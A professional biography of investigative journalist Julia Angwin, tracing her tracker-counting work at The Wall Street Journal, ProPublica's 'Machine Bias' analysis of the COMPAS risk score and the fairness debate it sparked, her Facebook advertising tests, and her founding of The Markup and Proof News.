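# Julia Angwin: a professional biography, from The Wall Street Journal to Proof News

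## Education, early reporting and The Wall Street Journal, to 2013

Julia Angwin is an American investigative journalist who writes about technology companies and how their products affect people. Much of her work is algorithmic accountability reporting, which tests what an automated system does to people, usually by collecting data on its outputs. She founded two nonprofit newsrooms, The Markup and Proof News. As of late 2026, she is a contributing Opinion writer for The New York Times and, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Julia Angwin*, directs the Independent Media + Audience Project at the center, which is part of the Harvard Kennedy School. Earlier, she spent thirteen years at The Wall Street Journal, where she began pairing reporters with engineers, an approach she used in much of her later reporting.

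### Training and first jobs

Angwin grew up in Palo Alto, California, learned to code in the fifth grade and worked summers at a Hewlett-Packard demonstration center. Breaking Math's *Can Math Save Journalism?*, a write-up of a podcast interview with her, describes her father as a mathematician at an early digital mapping company and her mother as a nuclear chemist who worked on pipe corrosion. Other accounts describe her parents as university professors who moved to the area in 1974 to join the personal computer industry. Angwin has said she grew up thinking her only choices in life were hardware and software.

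She studied mathematics at the University of Chicago, where she edited the student newspaper, the Chicago Maroon, in her last year and graduated in 1992. She worked briefly as a business writer at the Contra Costa Times, then covered Congress for regional papers at States News Service in Washington. In 1996 she joined the San Francisco Chronicle as a technology reporter. She covered the software industry, including the federal antitrust case against Microsoft, and led an investigation that found that few Black and Latino people worked in Silicon Valley and that the US Department of Labor had cited many of the leading firms for affirmative action violations.

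In 1998, Columbia University gave her a Knight-Bagehot Fellowship in business journalism. She stayed for an MBA with a concentration in accounting, which she finished in 1999. The Journal hired her in 2000 to cover business and technology from New York.

### The 2003 Pulitzer Prize

Angwin's biographies call her a Pulitzer winner, which she is as a member of a large team. According to the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page (2003), the Journal's staff won that year's prize for Explanatory Reporting for stories on the "roots, significance and impact of corporate scandals in America". The paper had entered the stories for the Public Service prize, and the jury moved them to Explanatory Reporting. The credit reads "Staff", with no bylines or list of articles, so it doesn't show which stories were hers.

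Columbia Journalism School's *2002* gives a little more detail. It lists Angwin with David Wessel, Laurie Cohen, Mark Maremont and Theo Francis as Columbia alumni who shared the prize, and it links to one article in the series, from June 20, 2002, on why so many boardroom offenders had surfaced at once. It does not match articles to people either. Angwin's share in the prize is well attested, but the award does not show how large that share was.

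### *Stealing MySpace*

Her first book, *Stealing MySpace: The Battle to Control the Most Popular Website in America*, came out in March 2009. It is a business history of the social network, centered on the 2005 purchase of its parent company, Intermix Media, by Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation. The media group Viacom had also wanted Intermix. By the time the book came out, News Corporation had owned the Journal for more than a year, so Angwin was writing about her own employer's biggest internet deal.

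Michael Agger, who reviewed the book for The New York Times, thought Angwin's account of the purchase was meticulous and "so granular that it passes through boring into surreal". While working on the book, she came across data scraping, the automated copying of what people post on websites, and she later traced her interest in surveillance to that discovery.

### "What They Know"

Angwin, by then the Journal's senior technology editor, led the team behind its privacy series "What They Know", which began in July 2010. The team wanted to know how much tracking software popular websites put on a visitor's computer, and who ended up with the information.

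Interviews could not have answered that, partly because many website operators, the team found, did not know themselves. Angwin therefore looked for someone who could measure it. Ashkan Soltani, a privacy researcher, recalls in *Wall Street Journal's "What They Know" Series* that she approached him because of KnowPrivacy, a study of web tracking he had worked on at Berkeley. He became the main technical consultant for many of the stories, and the work included building software that crawled the web for trackers and recorded how often each one appeared.

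Angwin explained the procedure in August 2010 on public radio, in Fresh Air's *Tracking The Companies That Track You Online* (2010). The researcher started with a clean computer and cleared off any trackers left from earlier browsing. He then went to each of the 50 most popular websites in the United States, tried to open 20 pages on each, and looked at what the visit had installed or set running. He counted the three most common kinds of tracker:

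- Cookies are small text files stored on the visitor's computer, most of which hold a unique ID number.
- Flash cookies do a similar job, but the Flash video player stores them.
- Beacons are pieces of code that run while a page is open and can observe what the visitor does there, occasionally down to the keystrokes.

Visits to the 50 sites produced 3,180 tracking files in total, or about 64 per site. Dictionary.com had the most, with 234 trackers from one visit, 11 of which the site itself had installed. Wikipedia installed none. The team also tested the Journal's own site and found 60. The 50 sites accounted for roughly 40 percent of American page views, according to the front-page story, whose opening the blog Planned Society (2010) reproduced. According to the same story, Google, Microsoft and the measurement firm Quantcast had placed the most trackers.

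CJR, the Columbia Journalism Review, noted in its coverage of the launch that nearly a third of the files were innocuous, used for example to remember a password or tally a site's most popular articles. The other 2,224 came from 131 companies, many of which built consumer profiles for sale. The number of files is also a poor measure of how many companies are watching. In his 2011 Senate testimony, *Testimony of Ashkan Soltani*, Soltani put the average in the earlier Berkeley study at 12 trackers on each of the top 100 sites, and he seems to have been counting separate organizations. The difference between 12 and 64 therefore doesn't show that tracking quintupled in a year.

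To show what a profile looked like, Angwin opened *The Web's New Gold Mine* (2010), the lead article, with Ashley Hayes-Beaty, a 26-year-old in Nashville. A cookie had given her computer an ID number. When she typed her favorite films into a website, a beacon captured them, and the company Lotame added them to the file under that number, along with her age and hometown. Profiles like hers sold for a tenth of a penny. Some of the trade ran through exchanges such as BlueKai, where advertisers placed standing bids for groups such as people who had just searched for a car.

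Angwin told Fresh Air that the tracking companies generally did not have people's names and that capturing keystrokes was rare. She knew of no outright fraud. She worried partly about how the data might be used in future. For instance, a health insurer might buy data on people who read about certain diseases, though she said the team had not seen that happen. She also doubted that people were anonymous just because a company lacked their names, when it knew nearly everything else about them.

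The team was surprised to find that website operators often didn't know what their sites were installing, because a tracker could arrive inside an advertisement or another tracker. Soltani, however, told a Senate committee that third-party trackers can appear only with the site's knowledge and consent. Both accounts are probably right in part, because operators agree to carry an advertising company's material but never learn what it contains.

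Later installments used the same approach on other targets. Fifty sites popular with children and teenagers placed 4,123 trackers, about 82 per site, which was more than the general sites did. Of 101 smartphone apps, 56 sent the phone's unique ID to other companies without the user's awareness or consent, and 47 sent its location. In 2012 Soltani found that Google had been bypassing the privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. That December the team reported that several companies were varying prices and offers based on what they could learn about each customer. The pricing story is the closest of these to the work Angwin did next, because it tested an automated system's decisions about people as well as its data collection.

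Other stories involved less engineering. *Judges Weigh Phone Tracking*, a page of Angwin's Journal work, includes summaries of a story about scrapers who broke into private PatientsLikeMe forums where people discussed their emotional disorders, and another about police who tracked thousands of Americans a year through their cellphones, often with little judicial oversight.

Academics had been counting trackers before Angwin did, and she hired one of them. She added a newspaper's reach and reporters who could find Hayes-Beaty and get the companies to respond. She also had the results put into an online database where readers could look up sites they used, which she described as new for the Journal. Soltani came away convinced that investigative journalism would increasingly need what he called "geek-intensive research".

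### The response

Days later, on August 5, 2010, Representatives Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Joe Barton, a Republican, wrote to the 15 companies whose sites had the most trackers in the Journal's test. Edward Markey's office (2010) published their questions, which covered what the companies collected, whether they targeted people by health or financial status, and how a user could refuse. The two later released the replies, which Markey said left him concerned about whether consumers could effectively shield their browsing.

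In December 2010 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US privacy regulator, issued a preliminary staff report that suggested a "Do Not Track" mechanism, most likely a browser setting that would let people refuse to have their browsing recorded. The series may have added pressure, but the commission's review was already under way. Angwin had told Fresh Air in August that the commission had been holding privacy roundtables all year and planned to issue guidelines by the end of it.

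The advertising industry fought back. Randall Rothenberg, head of its trade group, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, wrote in USA Today that "activists who want to obstruct essential Internet technologies" were behind the controversy (quoted in AdExchanger's *Rothenberg Brings IAB Perspective To Privacy Debate*). The group also asked its members to fund a campaign defending the industry, according to IAPP (2010), the association of privacy professionals. BlueKai's chief executive, Omar Tawakol, called the series "misleading at best" and asked for a less polarized discussion, according to AdExchanger's *BlueKai CEO Tawakol Discusses Transparency And The WSJ*.

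These replies objected to the word "spying" and to the prospect of regulation, but did not dispute the counts. The evidence went against Rothenberg's better argument, that users already had the tools to control their privacy. Angwin pointed out that people could opt out company by company only if they knew which companies were tracking them. The industry had a single page for opting out of them all, but it worked by placing another cookie. In October 2010 the trade associations opened a website to promote a small icon that would explain targeted advertisements. Soltani told the Senate the following March that, by one firm's figures, users had clicked on the icon in 0.004 percent of the ads that carried it.

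### Dating the awards

The official biography on Angwin's website gives the wrong years for two honors the series received, and other institutions have copied the error. It lists the team as winning a Gerald Loeb Award, a leading prize for business journalism, in 2010 and as a Pulitzer finalist in 2011. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Julia Angwin* gives the same dates.

On June 28, 2011, Angwin won the Loeb Award for Online Enterprise with Emily Steel, Scott Thurm, Christina Tsuei, Paul Antonson, Jill Kirschenbaum and Jovi Juan (UCLA Anderson School of Management, 2011; Roush, 2011).

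The Journal's privacy reporting was a Pulitzer finalist, meaning an entry that the jury nominated but that did not win, in 2012. The Journal also had a finalist in Explanatory Reporting in 2011, which may have added to the confusion, but the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page (2011) shows that it was a series on Medicare fraud. Dean Starkman, a former Journal reporter, wrote in CJR that spring that he had expected "What They Know" to win and was surprised it had not even been a finalist. He had noticed corrections on a couple of the stories, but none looked major to him. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page (2012) lists the Journal's staff for work on how corporations and public officials harvest data from "cellphones and computers", which fits the later stories on apps and police tracking. Both of Angwin's dates are exactly one year early, most likely because someone dated the prizes by when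 the work appeared.

### *Dragnet Nation* and the move to ProPublica

Angwin's second book, *Dragnet Nation*, grew out of the series. Times Books published it in February 2014. The book describes her attempts to keep her own data from companies and governments, after she had reported on how they collect data about nearly everyone. She used tools including Tails, an operating system designed to leave no trace on the computer that runs it.

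The Economist, Kirkus Reviews and the Los Angeles Times all reviewed the book favorably. The Economist's reviewer concluded that keeping one's privacy is harder than most people think. That is a fair reading of the experiment, though a test on one unusually well-informed person can only hint at how others would fare. In an interview with the broadcaster Bill Moyers that March, Angwin called reporters "the canary in the coal mine" because they have sources to protect and so feel the effects of total surveillance first.

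By then she had moved to ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom. Accounts differ on whether she moved in 2013 or 2014. On her website, Angwin lists her time at the Journal as ending in 2013 and her time at ProPublica as starting in 2014, which would explain the disagreement. The same page misdates two awards by a year, so it is not fully reliable, but 2014 is the better date for her start at ProPublica.

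## ProPublica and the testing of algorithms, 2014 to 2018

At ProPublica, Angwin moved from counting what companies collect about people to testing software used to make decisions about them. Her best-known investigation there, "Machine Bias", appeared in May 2016. She paired reporters with engineers, as she had at the Journal. She wrote it with Surya Mattu, a contributing researcher, Lauren Kirchner, a reporting fellow, and Jeff Larson, the data editor, who later founded The Markup with her and had a part in her dismissal from it.

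### "Machine Bias"

The investigation examined risk scores, which software assigns to defendants to predict whether police will arrest them again. The team tested COMPAS, which the company Northpointe sold to courts and jails. COMPAS uses 137 questions, some of which defendants answer themselves, such as whether a parent ever went to jail. None is about race. Scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe kept the calculation secret, so the team compared the predictions with what happened afterwards.

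ProPublica's *Machine Bias* opens with two people from Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman, took a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and got a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, a white man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and got a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for another theft. The article's case rests on its statistics, since reporters can always find a striking pair.

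The team described its method in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* and put the data and calculations online. It chose Broward because the county used COMPAS in deciding whom to release before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office provided scores from 2013 and 2014 for 18,610 people, 11,757 of whom were scored before trial. The team downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. Typing errors in the records caused some false matches, and in a random check of 400 cases, about 3.75 percent were wrong.

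ProPublica counted people as reoffenders if they faced a new charge within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Its main comparison covered 7,214 people and treated a medium or high score as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
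| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged. For Black defendants, it was 805 out of 1,795, or 44.8 percent. (ProPublica gave 44.9 percent, but it seems to have rounded twice.) The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS did not flag. COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white ones, and it missed white reoffenders far more often than Black ones.

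ProPublica also called the score "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip", because 61 percent of the people it flagged reoffended. The right comparison is with flagging people at random, which would have been right 45 percent of the time, since 45 percent of the sample reoffended. Of the people flagged for violent crime, 20 percent went on to commit one, compared with about 11 percent of everyone in that sample. COMPAS therefore had some predictive value, but not much.

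Most of the evidence that scores changed how defendants were treated came from outside Broward. In Wisconsin, a judge who had seen Paul Zilly's scores threw out a plea deal for a year in county jail and gave him two years in prison. Northpointe's co-founder, Tim Brennan, later testified that he hadn't designed the software for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without COMPAS. In Broward, defendants with higher scores were held slightly longer before trial, but ProPublica acknowledged that poverty could explain this, since poorer defendants struggle to pay bond.

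### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe, which now trades as Equivant, published a 37-page critique. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company argued that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest regardless of the defendant's race. ProPublica's own table supports this. Among defendants whom COMPAS flagged, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended.

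This measure is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, partly because of ProPublica's wording. ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged, while Northpointe measured how many of the flagged people reoffended. ProPublica labelled its 44.9 percent figure for Black defendants "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", which a reader could take to mean that 44.9 percent of flagged Black defendants did not reoffend. The correct figure for that is 37 percent, compared with 41 percent for white defendants.

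A score can pass Northpointe's test and fail ProPublica's without treating anyone differently by race. For example, in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60 percent of flagged people might reoffend, and the score might flag 60 percent of those who reoffend.

- In one group, 500 people reoffend. The score flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60 percent of all the flags, so there are 500 flags, and 200 of them fall on people who don't reoffend. The false positive rate is 200/500, or 40 percent.
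- In the other group, 300 people reoffend. The score flags 180 of them, out of 300 flags in all, so 120 flags fall on people who don't reoffend. The false positive rate is 120/700, or 17 percent.

The whole difference comes from how many people reoffend in each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

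Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the share of the group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot have the same FPR and the same FNR. In the Broward data, p was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap ProPublica found follows from the difference in p. Changing only p in the white defendants' figures, to the Black defendants' 51 percent, raises the false positive rate from 23.5 to about 38 percent, most of the way to the Black defendants' 44.9 percent.

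In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that work as probabilities. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that about 30 percent of the people given a 30 percent chance of reoffending do reoffend, in each group. The second is that reoffenders get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-reoffenders do too. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups reoffend at the same rate, and it can meet them approximately only if it comes close to one of those two cases. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so a judge estimating risks by hand would face the same conflict.

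Both sides therefore had their main facts right. But ProPublica's headline called the software "biased against blacks", and an error-rate gap alone can't establish that. Northpointe's result doesn't make the gap harmless, either. Chouldechova described fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and the effect of the gap depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag added a year to a sentence, then on ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not have reoffended. Where a flag leads to drug treatment or other help instead, the gap matters much less and may even favor the group with more flags.

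Both sides counted arrests because nobody can observe all the crimes people commit, and neither could correct for the missing crimes with these data. American police clear fewer than half of violent crimes and about a fifth of property crimes. If they are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, some of the difference between 51 and 39 percent comes from policing, and a score that looks equally accurate for both groups may not be.

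### What survived the critiques

The harshest academic reply came from three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, published in Federal Probation in September 2016. They worried that the story would discredit risk assessment just when it might help reduce the prison population. Using ProPublica's data, they tested whether a score predicted the same outcome in each group, the usual standard for educational and psychological tests. They found that 75 percent of high-risk Black defendants and 73 percent of high-risk white defendants were rearrested. For either race, COMPAS ranked a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 70 percent of the time.

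This is good evidence for Northpointe's claim, but it does not change the error rates. Some of Northpointe's other objections were weaker. The company complained that its scales were built for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* pointed out that pretrial release was the score's main use in Broward, which seems a sufficient reason to test it there. Northpointe also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones. ProPublica had followed Northpointe's own manual, and when it counted only high scores, the gap in false positives grew to 16 percent against 5.

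The critics were right about one of the statistical tests. ProPublica's team had based its conclusion that COMPAS performed differently by race partly on an effect with a p-value of 0.0578. That misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and it is weak evidence in a sample of over 10,000.

ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score, even after adjusting for criminal history, later offending, age and sex. This finding is harder to judge. Flores and colleagues thought it was backwards to use later offending to predict an earlier score. ProPublica replied that it was looking for an association, not making a forecast. Chouldechova looked only at people who did not reoffend and still found a sizeable gap after similar adjustments, so the association looks real. It doesn't show that race itself causes the higher scores, because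 the adjustments leave out most of what the COMPAS questionnaire covers.

ProPublica also mistakenly wrote, when defending itself, that among defendants with higher scores, white defendants were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants. In its own table, the rates were 59 percent for white defendants and 63 percent for Black defendants. The team had misread the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending from each group's starting point, not the resulting odds.

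A more serious error apparently went unnoticed for three years while researchers used ProPublica's data as a standard test dataset for work on fairness. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the dates when people received their scores. The criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped the people scored after that date who had not reoffended but kept the 998 who had. This raised the reoffending rate to 45.1 percent, when it should have been 36.2 percent.

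Correcting the error did not change the central finding. The false positive rates stayed the same because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the error had added none of those. The false negative rates barely changed. But the share of flagged people who reoffended fell from 63 to 55 percent for Black defendants and from 59 to 49 percent for white defendants, according to Barenstein. Reoffending rates still differed by race after the correction, at 43 percent for Black defendants and 30 percent for white defendants, so the two definitions of fairness still conflicted.

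The original analysis also found a difference between women and men that got far less attention. Of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5 percent reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of the men. Because women and men with the same rating reoffended at different rates, COMPAS failed the kind of test that Northpointe preferred. The company sold a separate version for women, but Broward did not use it.

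### Facebook's advertisements

In October 2016, Angwin and her colleague Terry Parris Jr. tested Facebook by buying a housing advertisement that excluded people with Black, Hispanic and Asian American "ethnic affinities". *Facebook Is Letting Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* reported that advertisers could hide advertisements from people based on these affinities, which Facebook inferred from their activity on the site. Facebook approved the reporters' advertisement in 15 minutes, as the campaign group Free Press noted in a petition. Federal law bans racial discrimination in housing advertisements, and the civil rights lawyer John Relman called the result "horrifying", according to Speed Matters' *Facebook allows advertisers to exclude users by race*.

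One purchase showed that Facebook's checks could fail, but not how many landlords had used the option. Two weeks later, Facebook promised to stop advertisers from filtering by ethnicity in ads for housing, jobs or credit (*Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016)).

In November 2017 Angwin, Ariana Tobin and Madeleine Varner tested Facebook again by buying dozens of rental advertisements that excluded groups such as African Americans, Jews and people interested in wheelchair ramps (Brasuell, 2017, *Facebook Still Allowing Discriminatory Housing Ads*). Facebook again approved several of them within minutes. It called this "a failure in our enforcement" (Jewish News, *Facebook still lets ads discriminate against Jews and other minorities*), and a week later it temporarily disabled all racial exclusions.

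Users sued Facebook in California soon after the first story, and the company argued that federal law gave it immunity for what advertisers did. When fair housing groups sued in March 2018, ProPublica repeated its test and found that Facebook now blocked exclusion by race. It still let advertisers exclude people interested in Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network, which had nearly the same effect. Angwin had also reported, with The New York Times, that large employers were showing job advertisements only to younger users, and a union sued several of them.

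In March 2019 Facebook settled with the fair housing groups, the union and other plaintiffs for just under $5 million. It agreed to set up a separate system for housing, job and credit advertisements, in which advertisers could not target people by age, gender or ZIP code. Peter Romer-Friedman, one of the lawyers in these cases, later represented Angwin against Grammarly. The federal government brought its own case, and in June 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to pay a penalty of $115,054 and to change how its software chooses who sees housing advertisements. Angwin's purchases had not tested how the software makes this choice. It may show an advertisement mostly to one group even when the advertiser excludes nobody.

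Facebook closed the particular loophole Angwin had found, but slowly and under legal pressure. It did not remove racial categories such as "African-American multicultural affinity" until 2020. The Markup's *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It* (2021) described the company's approach as piecemeal, but Angwin was The Markup's editor-in-chief by then, so the assessment was not independent. Proxies for race are much harder to remove than explicit racial labels, and Angwin wrote about the advertisements again in a 2023 column.

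Angwin, Larson, Mattu, Kirchner and Parris were finalists for the 2017 Pulitzer Prize in Explanatory Reporting for their 2016 stories on algorithms in criminal justice, online shopping and social media. "Machine Bias" also won a Scripps Howard award.

### "Automating Hate"

Her other major Facebook project, "Automating Hate", looked at how the company decided which posts to delete. In June 2017 Angwin and the journalist Hannes Grassegger published details from internal documents used to train Facebook's moderators. The rules banned attacks on people by "protected" traits, such as race, sex and religion. A group defined by two protected traits was also protected, but adding an unprotected trait, such as age or occupation, removed the protection. "White men" were therefore protected, while "black children" were not, because age was an unprotected trait. Facebook wanted rules that thousands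 of moderators could apply in the same way everywhere, but this one took no account of which groups were more vulnerable.

The team also tested how well Facebook followed its own rules. It asked readers to send in posts that they thought the company had handled wrongly, and received more than 900. That December it asked Facebook about 49 of them. Facebook admitted that its moderators had made the wrong call on 22 by its own standards, and it corrected some of these mistakes only after a reporter asked. Because readers had picked out posts that angered them, the sample can't be used to estimate how often moderators erred overall. The series won a Gerald Loeb Award in 2018.

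## The two newsrooms she founded: The Markup and Proof News

Angwin and Larson left ProPublica in April 2018 to start their own newsroom. At ProPublica they had worked with a half-time programmer and an occasional researcher, but Angwin wanted a team of about 20. She told Schmidt (2018), in *Watch out, algorithms*, that she and ProPublica had discussed building the team there and agreed that she should do it elsewhere. She had raised no money before she left, because ProPublica also depends on donations and she thought it wrong to seek funds for another nonprofit while working there.

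The third co-founder was Sue Gardner, who had run the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. By September 2018 The Markup had $23 million. Craig Newmark, founder of the classified-ads site Craigslist, gave $20 million, the Knight Foundation gave $2 million, and other donors gave the rest. Angwin expected the money to last about four years. She ruled out advertising and funding from corporations or governments.

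In Angwin's experience, reporters settled on a story first and then ordered data from the data desk "like it's a hamburger". At The Markup, she wanted people with technical and statistical skills to join each investigation at the start.

### The 2019 dismissal

Gardner fired Angwin by email on the evening of April 22, 2019, before The Markup had published anything. Larson backed the decision and took over as editor.

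Angwin had already written to Newmark asking him to step in, and CJR's *The Markup ousts editor in chief Julia Angwin, prompting resignations* (2019) includes the full letter. She wrote that Gardner wanted The Markup to be a "cause" and not a "publication", favored job candidates who were more negative about technology companies, and urged headlines such as "Facebook is a dumpster fire". On March 29 Gardner had asked Angwin to step down and write opinion columns, and Angwin had refused. Angwin also said that Gardner had refused to stay unless she became chief executive, and had promised Angwin a contract protecting her job as editor but never signed one.

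Gardner and Larson denied any change of mission. Larson blamed Angwin's failure to grow the company as fast as the founders had planned. Gardner gave CJR her version and her notes of their meetings for *Here’s what happened inside The Markup* (2019). She said Angwin had hired three of the seven people she should have hired by December 2018. She also said Angwin had spent almost a month of the first year away from the office, avoided meetings and resisted formal performance assessments. When they finally discussed a contract, Gardner said, Angwin asked for three years' salary if the company dismissed her for any reason. Angwin replied that she had never refused performance reviews and that promoting The Markup at conferences was part of her job. She admitted she could improve as a manager.

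Gardner shared the spreadsheet of candidates. CJR reported that it scored people on their views of technology companies, their awards, their fame, whether they were "justice seeking" and their social class, which Gardner guessed. Gardner said she was looking for skeptics because so much technology coverage repeated press releases. The spreadsheet fits her explanation about as well as it fits Angwin's. The line between accountability reporting and advocacy was thin anyway, since the 2018 mission statement had promised to "raise the cost of bad behavior and spur reforms".

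All seven members of Angwin's editorial staff signed a statement of confidence in her, which said she had kept them on track for a July launch. Five of them resigned. This is strong evidence that she was a good editor to work for, but weaker evidence about Gardner's complaint, which was mostly that Angwin neglected executive duties her reporters wouldn't see.

More than 145 journalists and researchers signed a letter supporting Angwin, and within days Newmark and the other funders said they would reassess their support. (CJR disclosed that Newmark also funds it.) On August 6, 2019, The Markup (2019) announced that Angwin was back as editor-in-chief. Nabiha Syed, a media lawyer from BuzzFeed, became president, and Gardner and Larson were gone. Angwin and Syed would each report directly to an independent board.

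### Launch and departure

The Markup launched on February 25, 2020 with a newsroom of 19. Its lead story, published with Consumer Reports, examined a formula Allstate used to adjust car insurance prices. The reporters found that in Maryland the formula amounted to a "suckers list" of customers who already spent a lot and could be charged still more. According to Nieman Lab's *Big tech is watching you. Who’s watching big tech?* (2020), the accompanying explanation of the reporters' method ran to more than 5,000 words and 21 footnotes.

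The site also promised readers that no outside company would track them there. To keep that promise, the staff spent five weeks looking for a newsletter service that wouldn't track who opened the emails. They rejected eight companies before a small Dutch firm agreed to build one.

In 2022 Stephen Adler, a former editor-in-chief of Reuters, took over as interim editor. Angwin became editor-at-large and an adviser to the board, a role in which she would write and speak, Talking Biz News reported. She left The Markup in February 2023. By January 2026 it had become part of CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California, according to The Markup's *Could this mysterious website influence the 2026 election?* (2026).

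### The method, step by step

Angwin thinks that aiming for objectivity leads reporters to give weak and strong claims equal weight. She would rather they borrowed from science. Her farewell letter to readers of The Markup describes the approach, which comes down to five steps:

1. Choose a subject by how many people the problem affects, even if it is no secret. Anyone could see that Google filled its results pages with its own products, but The Markup spent nearly a year measuring how much.
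2. State a hypothesis that evidence can test. "Facebook is irredeemably bad" doesn't qualify. The claim that Facebook broke its promise to stop recommending political groups during the presidential election does.
3. Collect the data, since companies rarely publish figures that critics could use against them. For the Facebook question, Mattu assembled a panel of more than 1,000 people who shared data from their accounts.
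4. Ask others to find the mistakes. Statisticians and subject experts look at the analysis first. Then comes what Angwin calls adversarial review, in which the subject of the investigation receives the data, code and analysis before publication. She never shares the article itself.
5. Publish the data, the code and the method, including the limitations. Angwin calls this "show your work".

Adversarial review depends on the other side taking part. Allstate had the analysis and code for about three months and raised no specific objection. That is mildly reassuring, but it could just as well reflect legal caution. Outsiders can also catch errors after publication, though a researcher found the follow-up error in the "Machine Bias" data only after three years.

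Emmanuel Martinez investigated racial bias in mortgage approvals for The Markup, but he could not get applicants' credit scores because the government doesn't release them. He disclosed this limitation, but disclosing it didn't remove it. Lenders rely heavily on credit scores, so some of the difference he found could come from them. Three federal agencies nevertheless cited his work when they announced a plan against mortgage discrimination.

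Angwin called the Facebook panel a representative sample. Its size can't establish that, because people who agree to share their data may differ from those who don't. But testing the hypothesis didn't require a representative sample. If Facebook had promised to stop recommending political groups, finding such recommendations in the panel was enough to show that it hadn't stopped.

### The Amazon study

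The Markup's 2021 investigation of Amazon shows why the analysis matters as much as the data. To test whether Amazon put its own brands at the top of its search results, the team scraped thousands of searches. They found that Amazon brands and products exclusive to Amazon made up 5.8 percent of the products but held the first position 19.5 percent of the time, more than three times their share.

That gap alone doesn't prove favoritism. A site that ranked products strictly by customer rating would still put Amazon's first in a fifth of searches if they had the best rating in that many. The team had to find out whether Amazon's products ranked first because they were better or because they were Amazon's.

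Leon Yin, the data journalist on the project, used a random forest, which builds many decision trees. Each tree learns a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a product has more than a certain number of reviews, from a random part of the data. The trees then vote on which products will come first. An analyst can also measure how much each factor contributes to the predictions. Yin compared being an Amazon brand with factors such as star ratings and the number of reviews. Being an Amazon brand mattered far more than all the other factors combined.

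This makes the innocent explanation much harder to believe, but doesn't rule it out. A random forest weighs only the factors in its data, and Amazon has information that outsiders don't, such as how often people who see a product buy it.

Congress took up the finding because Amazon had told a House antitrust inquiry that it did not favor its own products in search. In October 2021, members of the House Judiciary Committee asked the company to back up its testimony. In March 2022, they asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Amazon and some of its executives had criminally obstructed Congress. They accused the company of misleading the committee and withholding documents, relying on reporting by The Markup and several other news organizations. The referral concerned possible obstruction, not whether the rankings broke antitrust law.

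Angwin has given The Markup generous credit for influencing policy. In her farewell letter, after mentioning the Google study, she wrote that "this type of work has an impact" and cited a European law that bans platforms from favoring their own services. But European regulators had fined Google in 2017, before The Markup existed, for favoring its shopping service. The study may have helped a case they had already made.

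### Proof News

Angwin launched her second newsroom, Proof News, on February 27, 2024. She argued in *A Letter From Our Founder* that the internet now has plenty of witnesses and storytellers, so journalists are most useful as analysts who can tell people whether what they see in their feeds is typical.

Proof kept the method and added a summary box, called an ingredients label, that lists a story's hypothesis, sample size, techniques, key findings and limitations. At The Markup, readers had to open a separate article to find most of this. Angwin doesn't claim the result is science. In an interview for Nieman Lab's *Proof News is Julia Angwin’s attempt to bring the scientific method* (2024), she called the scientific method "something I'm aiming toward but not aiming to achieve". Proof asks experts to check its work but has no formal peer review or ethics board, because journalism has to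 move faster.

The Markup had almost 30 people by then, while Proof started with six: Angwin, a chief operating officer, two reporters, an executive producer and the data editor Rina Palta, who came from The Markup. Proof had no charitable status of its own, so an established nonprofit called Aspiration acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving and administering donations on its behalf.

Angwin became both chief executive and editor-in-chief of Proof News. She said this gave her more control than she'd had as an editor reporting to someone else. Her choice is easy to understand, since she had let Gardner become chief executive of The Markup and Gardner fired her in 2019. The drawback is that nobody else in the newsroom has the authority to overrule her.

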